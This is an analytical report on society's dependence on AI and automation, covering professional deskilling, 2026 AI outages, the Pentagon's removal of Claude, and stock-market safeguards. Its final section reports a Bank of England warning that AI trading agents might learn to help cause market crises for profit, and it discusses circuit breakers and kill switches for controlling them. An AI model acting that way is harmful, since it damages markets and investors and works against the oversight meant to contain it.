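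A firm might still let itself run short of seniors because its managers leave before they have to deal with the shortage. Catrinescu simulates a firm whose managers plan about three years ahead. For a team that had ten seniors and fourteen juniors in 2022, AI saves about €367,000 a year by 2035 and leaves about €26,000 worth of work undone for lack of seniors. The undone work grows from 1.5% of the firm's work in 2035 to 9% in 2050. The firm could keep nearly enough seniors by giving juniors a fifth of the work that AI cannot do and having them do it unaided, but it would lose about 4% of its output every year to their mistakes.

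On those figures, even a patient firm might refuse, since it would give up 4% from the start to avoid a loss that is still only 1.5% in 2035. Catrinescu replies that output does not reflect most of the damage. By 2035 the firm has lost 41% of its capacity for work that AI cannot do, and its average junior needs 9 years to become a senior, up from 4.9. Several inputs are assumptions, including how quickly AI learns tasks that now need judgement, so the simulation is a better guide to the order of events than to their dates.

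This counter-view fits what Becker called specific training better than it fits general training. If a bank's staff forget how its old computer system works, the bank bears the loss, and longer-term targets for its managers might be enough to prevent it. If the bank stops training people in general accounting, it can recruit from other banks until they stop too. Catrinescu accepts that something is still shared across the market. AI suppliers learn from everyone who still does the work unaided, and no single firm's experts noticeably affect what they learn.

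### Levies, unaided practice and licences

Under a training levy, every firm pays into a fund that pays firms for teaching general skills. In the earlier example, each trainee is worth 25 to other employers, so the government could charge each firm 25 and pay 25 for each trainee. If every firm trained, each would be 20 ahead, as it would be without the levy. A firm that stopped training while the others continued would get 0, instead of the 25 it would get without the levy. A smaller grant of just over 5 per trainee would also be enough to make training worthwhile.

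The levy would pay for posts, but a junior who spends two years passing on AI's answers may learn little. Rules requiring practice without AI address this problem more directly. Singh and colleagues list several that institutions already use, such as making trainees complete a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or commit to a judgement before seeing AI's. Shell makes early-career staff frame a problem themselves before they turn to AI. For experienced staff, Lambiotte's result about who holds the skill suggests keeping some people who regularly work without AI, rather than giving everyone occasional refresher courses, which would leave the skill with AI users.

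Licensing could make such practice compulsory across a profession. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum years of medical training set a minimum for the effort people make to learn, which makes effort less elastic and collapse less likely. A licensing body could also test candidates without access to AI, and no firm could gain an advantage by skipping the requirement. But Lovett expects the greatest danger in professions without strong licensing, where a new body would have to start from nothing. Licences can also raise prices and protect existing members from competition. And requiring supervised experience does not create the junior posts that provide it, so licensing may need to be combined with a levy.

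Other proposals would tax or restrict AI itself. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) recommends a tax on AI use that rises as society's reliance on AI grows relative to what people can do unaided, but that ratio would be very hard to measure. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the knowledge-collapse model describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a cap would give patients and clients worse advice to keep professionals practising, and Kallel and El Louadi consider it politically infeasible. Requiring trainee doctors to form a diagnosis before seeing the AI's preserves some of the same practice, and the patient still benefits from the better answer.

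## Losing an AI supplier: the outage of September 2026 and the Pentagon's order to drop Claude

People lose skills over years, but an AI service can stop within minutes. Firms that use it then need fallback capacity, such as staff who can still do the work or a second supplier with room for more customers. Two events in 2026 give some idea of how much fallback capacity exists. On 3 September, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed within hours of one another. The other event was deliberate and much slower. In late February, the US government told the Pentagon to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months.

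### The morning of 3 September

Claude failed first, and Grok, xAI's model, failed within minutes. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex failed more than an hour later. The Pacific times below come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The three articles give different times for the end of OpenAI's outage.

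| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at the Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, first errors | 7:43 | 8:17 | A routing error |
| ChatGPT and Codex, later errors | After the first fix | 9:15 or 9:55 | None |

SpaceX, which owns xAI, confirmed the Memphis outage and apologised to its "compute partners", which rent computers from it. It did not name them, but Anthropic is one. In May, Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 AI chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month, and by November Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity.

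Anthropic had not said whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis. Claude and Grok failed within about seven minutes of each other, which makes a shared cause likely. But Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the Memphis fault may explain only part of the disruption. An early RTTNews (2026) report mentioned speculation about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but ITPro found that neither Azure nor its two main competitors had reported downtime.

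OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's earlier errors on a routing error, a fault in how it directs requests to its computers. Some people on X guessed that users locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits that guess, but OpenAI fixed the routing error at 8:17, an hour before Claude recovered and nearly two hours before Grok did. If displaced users had been the whole cause, ChatGPT should have kept failing until they had somewhere else to go. They may still have contributed to the later errors, for which OpenAI gave no cause.

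Buying from several suppliers didn't protect everyone. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies, but it also had problems, which its maker blamed on Grok and Claude failing at the same time, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google's Gemini was disrupted much less, so at least one large alternative was mostly available that morning.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that AI is becoming "operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on". The outage is only weak evidence for that. Users filed 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, so many people noticed, but most office work can wait three hours. Evidence of dependence would have to show what firms lost and whether that was more than the same work would have cost them before they adopted AI.

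### Counting bad days

Outages have become more common by one measure. The internet-testing company Ookla counted 6 major disruption days for leading AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports. A day counts if American users of a service file more than ten times as many problem reports as normal on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. Claude had 39 of the 51 days, Gemini 7, Microsoft's Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

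One service accounts for three-quarters of the bad days, having crossed the threshold on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, so these figures don't show that AI in general became eight times less reliable. The threshold also depends on how many reports a service normally gets. A service that normally gets 100 a day needs just over 1,000 for a major disruption, while one that normally gets 2,000 needs over 20,000.

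Growth in the number of users can also inflate the count, because more users file more reports about the same fault. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. If Ookla's "normal" volume reflects earlier months, a fast-growing service will cross the threshold more easily over time. The new users may also have caused real failures, but the count can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't measure how long an outage lasted or what it cost.

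### Why firms keep too little in reserve

A firm that pays for a backup also protects the businesses that rely on it, but those businesses don't share the cost. Suppose ten firms trade with one another and use the same AI supplier, which fails for one day a year. On that day, a firm without a backup loses 100, and its disruption costs the other nine a combined 100. Reserving capacity with a second supplier costs 120 a year.

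Each firm saves 20 by going without the reserved place, whatever the others do, so none pays for one. Each then loses 100 from its own disruption and 100 from the other nine firms' disruptions. Each would have been 80 better off if all ten had paid the 120. Going without is a dominant strategy, and the result is a tragedy of the commons.

A firm could also reserve nothing and plan to switch to the second supplier only when it needs to. Suppose that supplier has spare room for three of the ten firms. A single firm that has a problem with its own connection will find a place, but if the first supplier fails, all ten need one and seven are turned away, although each firm's plan looked sensible on its own. The spare room is therefore a shared resource, and too many firms can rely on it for years before they discover the shortage, when they all need it at once.

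The second supplier could add capacity, but the extra computers would earn little except during other companies' outages. In the first example, a reserved place prevents losses of 200 and costs 120, yet no firm would pay more than 100 for it. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which suppliers can add capacity to guard against shocks. The suppliers add too little because market power and missing contracts keep them from taking the full benefit into account. The paper favours rewarding investment in capacity, relying less on last-minute purchases and strengthening competition.

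Small weaknesses can also add up along a chain of suppliers. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) model firms that each need *m* kinds of input and have *n* possible suppliers for each kind. If a supply link works with probability *x*, the share of firms able to produce, *r*, satisfies

*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ.

The *r* appears on the right because a supplier can deliver only if its own suppliers have delivered. With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the formula gives these results for a very long chain.

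| Chance that a link works | Share of firms able to produce |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 84.4% | 79% |
| Slightly lower | 0% |

In the model, a fall in link strength from 95% to 90% does little harm, but a tiny fall near 84.4% stops all production. Firms can pay to strengthen their links, but Elliott and colleagues find that in networks of intermediate productivity they stop at the point where a tiny fall would halt production. This is always inefficient, because each firm considers its own output and ignores the customers further down the supply chain who would also benefit from a stronger link.

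The total collapse requires a very long supply chain. With four layers of suppliers, 78% of the firms in the last layer could still produce if each link worked 80% of the time. The chain from a data centre to an AI model to a coding tool to the firm that uses it is about that length, so the September outage fits the shortage of spare capacity better than the total collapse.

### What a larger failure cost

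The best available measure of what a shared supplier's failure can cost comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers one at a time. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and that their insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of it.

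CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.1 billion, so it could not have repaid even these customers in full. Its standard terms also limited most claims to the fees a customer had paid. A supplier that bears so little of the loss has too little reason to prevent it, although the risk of losing customers gives it some.

The same fault hurt some airlines far more than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while American Airlines was close to normal by the next day. Delta's software for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes, so much of the loss depended on the airline's own systems. Delta had a strong reason to prepare better because it bore the $500 million itself, but it had less reason to consider the days its passengers lost.

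The AI outage almost certainly cost much less than CrowdStrike's failure. Customers' computers kept working, and the services came back without customers having to repair anything. CrowdStrike's failure is a better guide to what might happen once AI runs tasks that cannot wait, such as assigning crews to aircraft.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating a technology supplier's failure as a shared problem. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. European supervisors also oversee the suppliers they designate as critical, and can demand information from them and inspect their premises. If a supplier refuses,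 the supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months.

The supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 names included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models.

Britain's rules also took effect in January 2025. Once the Treasury designates a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, regulators can require it to map the services it relies on, test how it would handle a failure and report serious incidents. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any suppliers.

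These powers would help with the uncertainty that followed 3 September. Dai told ITPro that firms cannot judge how likely such failures are to recur when suppliers don't explain them. A supervisor with authority over Anthropic could require it to say whether the fault was in Memphis, while a customer can only ask. A supervisor that collects every bank's exit plan could also check whether they all name the same second supplier, which no bank can tell from its own plan.

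Neither regime requires the second supplier to keep spare capacity, so the seven firms in the example could be left without a place under either one. Requiring all ten firms to reserve and pay for places would solve the problem, at 120 each. Most businesses that use AI are outside finance and fall under neither set of rules.

### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

The Pentagon has more control over its suppliers than any bank does, but it had let itself depend on a single supplier for advanced AI. Claude was the first advanced AI model it cleared for classified networks, in late 2024, and remained the only one until early 2026. Staff used Claude to summarise intelligence and search large collections of data, often through Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone footage and other military data.

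In early 2026, Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said a supplier must not restrict a critical capability. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, had warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael describing a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised they had no alternative.

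The talks failed. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Days earlier he had proposed using an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. That threat suggests the Pentagon found the technology hard to do without.

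### What the removal involved

A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using it for Pentagon work. The department's chief information officer could grant exceptions for critical operations that had no workable alternative. A contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* expected many requests for exceptions, partly because a contractor can struggle to prove that no component of its software came from Anthropic.

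A person close to Palantir told Scientific American, for its article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that installing a different model is simple. But the new model then has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network, and engineers have to reconnect it to each piece of software that used the old one. Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor, told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had built some of Maven's instructions and automated workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, and had to rebuild parts of the software.

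Staff also had to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that people who have learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes will keep looking for those mistakes even though the new model makes different ones.

Many Claude users resisted. According to Reuters, developers did not want to lose the AI agents they had built, and some staff delayed the change while they kept creating workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement. An official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. In some offices, people went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

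OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the February order, and the Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok were running on Maven by September. Michael said that users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as a success. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best of the models and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

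Accounts of when the removal ended also conflict. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier. On 5 October, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including through Maven and in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account contradicts Michael's unless they and he were describing different parts of Maven.

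Michael's later description was narrower than the October announcement and left room for other uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow.

If the October announcement is accurate, the removal took just over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed. It was still faster than Saunders had expected, and it happened during a war. Dropping Claude was therefore difficult but manageable, at least for an organisation with the Pentagon's money and authority.

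### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the order in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled the designation under one law illegal, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the rulings fit together. The first law requires a bad motive, which the California judge did not find. The appeals court held that the second law requires only a reasonable fear that the product might fail when the military needs it. The court cited Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its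 terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required a bad motive.

The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude, although the appeals ruling does not ban it from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

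### Changing supplier and working without AI

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was not a tragedy of the commons, because the buyer that chose the supplier also bore most of the burden of leaving it. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whichever company made it. The aircraft maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the order because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

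Competition between suppliers let the Pentagon drop Claude. OpenAI, Google and xAI had built their models for other customers, so the Pentagon could switch without having paid to keep an alternative ready. But competition also made it harder for one supplier to insist on limits. Anthropic refused two uses and lost the work to a rival within hours, much as companies in Critch's story lose business when they insist on human approval.

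The pressure was weaker than in the story, though. OpenAI had to amend its agreement after a public backlash, and Scientific American reports that it added the kind of surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic gained more than a million users a day in the week after the order. Refusing cost it a contract worth up to $200 million, but the publicity may have been worth more.

The case is encouraging for incremental control. The Pentagon had built Claude into important systems but could still remove it, because three other suppliers sold something similar. If the suppliers had all used the same data centre, or if no other model had been good enough, the Pentagon would have had to go back to Excel.

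The removal provides much less evidence about whether the Pentagon could work without AI, since it never tried to on any large scale and adopted more AI while removing Claude. By September, one official had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems, which had AI but did not allow agents. That is one person's estimate, and it compares better AI tools with worse ones. If it is even roughly right, working with no AI at all would disrupt work far more than changing supplier did, and the disruption will be greater as staff who remember the older methods leave.

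## Stock exchanges: an automated market and the controls added to it

As late as the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades in financial markets. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and nobody has tried to hand share trading back to people. Regulators and exchanges have been adding safeguards since the 1980s and have had to use them in several crises. Share trading is therefore the best available test of controlling automation incrementally.

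On a trading floor, people traded by voice and gesture. An electronic exchange keeps a list of offers and matches them by computer, taking the best price first and, when prices are equal, the earliest offer. Market makers offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the spread, which is the gap between their two prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose computers react in tiny fractions of a second, had taken over market making on most exchanges.

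Investors gained from the change because trading costs fell. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, note that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms began to compete over millionths of a second. Trading firms now compete for engineers and programmers, and a floor trader's skill at reading a crowd is much less useful. When COVID-19 closed the New York Stock Exchange's floor on 23 March 2020, electronic trading continued.

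Going back to trading by hand would be much harder. In 2015 the London Stock Exchange handled about 51 million messages a day on the shares of 350 companies, or nearly 1,700 a second. People would not have to handle all of these, since computers send many of them only in reaction to other computers. But a market run by hand would need thousands of floor traders, and few people have learned the work in the past twenty years.

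### Paying to be first

Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index at $100.01 each. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, and each share of the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. All of them saw the same public news, but the exchange processes messages one at a time, so if a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains 4 cents a share at the market maker's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

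Suppose such trades are worth $10 million a year in total, and two equally fast firms each win half of them. Either firm can rent a connection that is a few microseconds (millionths of a second) faster for $3 million a year, and if one firm is faster, it wins every trade. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps its old connection | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
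| **Firm keeps its old connection** | 5 | 0 |
| **Firm upgrades** | 7 | 2 |

Upgrading is a dominant strategy because it leaves the firm $2 million better off whether or not its rival upgrades. Once both have upgraded, each still wins half the races but is $3 million poorer than before.

Investors also lose, because the $10 million comes from market makers, who recover it by widening their spreads. If the two firms agreed to stop racing, they would save $6 million a year, but investors would still pay the $10 million.

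*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied one real trade of this kind, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the matching fund in New York. In 2005 a profitable gap between the two prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). By 2011 it lasted 7 milliseconds, but the typical profit from a gap had hardly changed. Competition had made firms much faster without reducing the total profit available, which was about $75 million a year.

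One trade is a poor guide to the whole market, so Aquilina and colleagues studied the London exchange's complete message traffic for 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, a total of 2.2 billion messages. Ordinary exchange data show only who won each race, but the message traffic also records failed attempts to buy or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

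The average share in the FTSE 100, Britain's index of its largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next participant by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. An average race was worth about £2, but the total was about £60 million a year in Britain. Extrapolated to share trading worldwide, the total is about $5 billion a year. Estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

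These sums measure what firms stand to win from the races, and firms may spend less than that on trying to win. The races cost investors about £5 on a trade of £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary savers need not worry about this, although ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, which matters to large funds. The races are a tragedy of the commons, but their cost is small compared with the savings from automation. As in *The AI Layoff Trap*, only the last part of the automation does more harm than good.

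Firms are probably still racing to trade first. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders reaching the Chicago futures exchange, CME, within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation, but the exchange's public data leave out the failed attempts to trade that would confirm it.

Budish and colleagues proposed to end the race by collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. A firm with a lead of 5 microseconds would benefit only if an auction fell between its message and its rival's, which would happen about once in 20,000 times. No major exchange had adopted these batch auctions by the time of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), though some had tried related ideas. The American exchange IEX, for instance, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives its computers time to update certain offers before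 a fast buyer can take them at an old price.

Regulators disagree about such delays. The firms that win races have reason to defend the present system. In the example, ending latency arbitrage would save investors $10 million a year but cost each firm the $2 million it still earns. Exchanges also earn money from the races by selling the firms fast data feeds and space beside the exchanges' computers.

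### The crash of 6 May 2010

Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled American markets all day when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (a type of S&P 500 future) worth $4.1 billion in total. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them again, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If these traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

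The two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. Their staff's official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives more detail on the timing.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
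| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini's price falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | CME's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, in a rising market |

The pause gave other traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group (2010) credits this with starting the recovery. But a second crisis had begun in individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were falling fast, while other exchanges carried on. Many firms' computers stopped trading because prices had moved so sharply. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many stopped that there were hardly any buyers left.

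Some orders then matched placeholder offers that market makers never expected anyone to accept. By 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow Jones index of leading shares had dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering most of the loss.

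Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". But the figures that Mother Jones (2010) quotes from the official findings suggest that the program mattered a great deal. Before the pause, long-term investors who were net sellers sold about 80,000 contracts, 35,000 of them through the program, while net buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program, these investors would have bought slightly more contracts than they sold, if everyone else had behaved the same way. The fund's sale took about 20 minutes in 2010. According to the official findings, the same fund had once taken over five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of human judgement and programs that took account of price.

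### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC traced the fault in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

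At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, the eighth server began sending orders with no working counter to stop it. Senior staff soon saw large holdings building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began sending the same faulty orders.

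Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 small customer orders had turned into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. People were watching throughout and had the authority to disconnect the system, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

Other investors received better or worse prices than they should have, but Knight bore most of the loss. It already had ample reason to have a second technician check the installation, so this was a failure of management rather than a tragedy of the commons.

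The SEC's rules already required brokers to have automatic checks, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about the firm's controls five months earlier. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. This is a weakness of incremental control, because a firm can fix each fault it finds and still miss others. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than the mistake had already cost.

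### Bands, halts and checks

After the 2010 crash, exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading the shares for five minutes. Exchanges also got rid of the placeholder offers at a penny.

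Market-wide halts, often called circuit breakers, date from 1988. The 2010 crash was too small to trigger one, and IEX (2020) describes a consensus that a halt would have helped. Exchanges therefore lowered the thresholds. All share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes at 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

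A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires each broker to run pre-trade risk checks. The broker's computers must block orders that look mistaken or would exceed limits on credit or capital. How well these checks work depends on how the broker sets them up. At Knight, the account where the unexplained trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

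### March 2020 and other tests

Market-wide trading halts had occurred only once, in 1997, before the pandemic triggered four in ten days (Westlaw Journal, 2020). The times and closing prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
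| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, and prices soon became less erratic. The slowest step was at CME, where staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. They were about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

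The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was judging a system that its own members ran. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more erratic and spreads wider immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts increased trading and encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. In 2022 the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, published research that found no rush to sell as a halt approached. Critics of circuit breakers had feared one because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell first.

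Prices still ended each day far lower, because the halts could not change the news about the pandemic. March 2020 also did not test the controls against another failure like Knight's, since the computers were reacting to a real emergency and working much as their owners intended.

On 24 August 2015, price bands halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it hard to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading. In June 2024, a software fault in the bands halted trading in dozens of shares in New York, and Berkshire Hathaway's shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value. Exchanges cancelled the mistaken trades and changed how shares reopen after a halt, but each added control can also fail.

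### AI agents as traders

The program that sold the E-minis and Knight's Power Peg both followed fixed rules that an engineer could have read and tested beforehand. An AI agent that chooses its own strategy is harder to check. In April 2025, the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that AI models might learn that market crises are profitable for the firms using them, and then help to cause one (News Sniffer, *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*).

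According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but the risk could grow quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that trading firms used more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. Firms struggle to predict what such systems will do and to set reliable limits on them, which has held back fully autonomous trading. This obstacle may weaken if AI starts to outperform older models in tests.

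Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, a charge the Bank rejected. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes the simulations the Bank was running. In one project, AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market while central banks watch how the agents behave together.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). Seers (2026) reports that she said existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything they do. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if AI systems malfunctioned.

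Price bands and market-wide halts should work on AI traders too, because they are triggered by prices, not by how a trader reached a decision. But a halt helps only if it leads some traders to act differently. In 2010, a five-second pause was long enough for buyers with a different view to come forward. Breeden also warned, in remarks quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, that AI agents could amplify a crisis if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways. If most traders relied on the same few models, they might all resume selling after a 15-minute halt.

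### Why trading was easier to control than production might be

None of these controls returned trading to people. When a halt ends, computers match the waiting orders and resume trading. Society remains dependent on automated exchanges but can still stop them briefly and change their rules. This supports a limited version of incremental control, in which people contain the failures of a system they no longer know how to replace.

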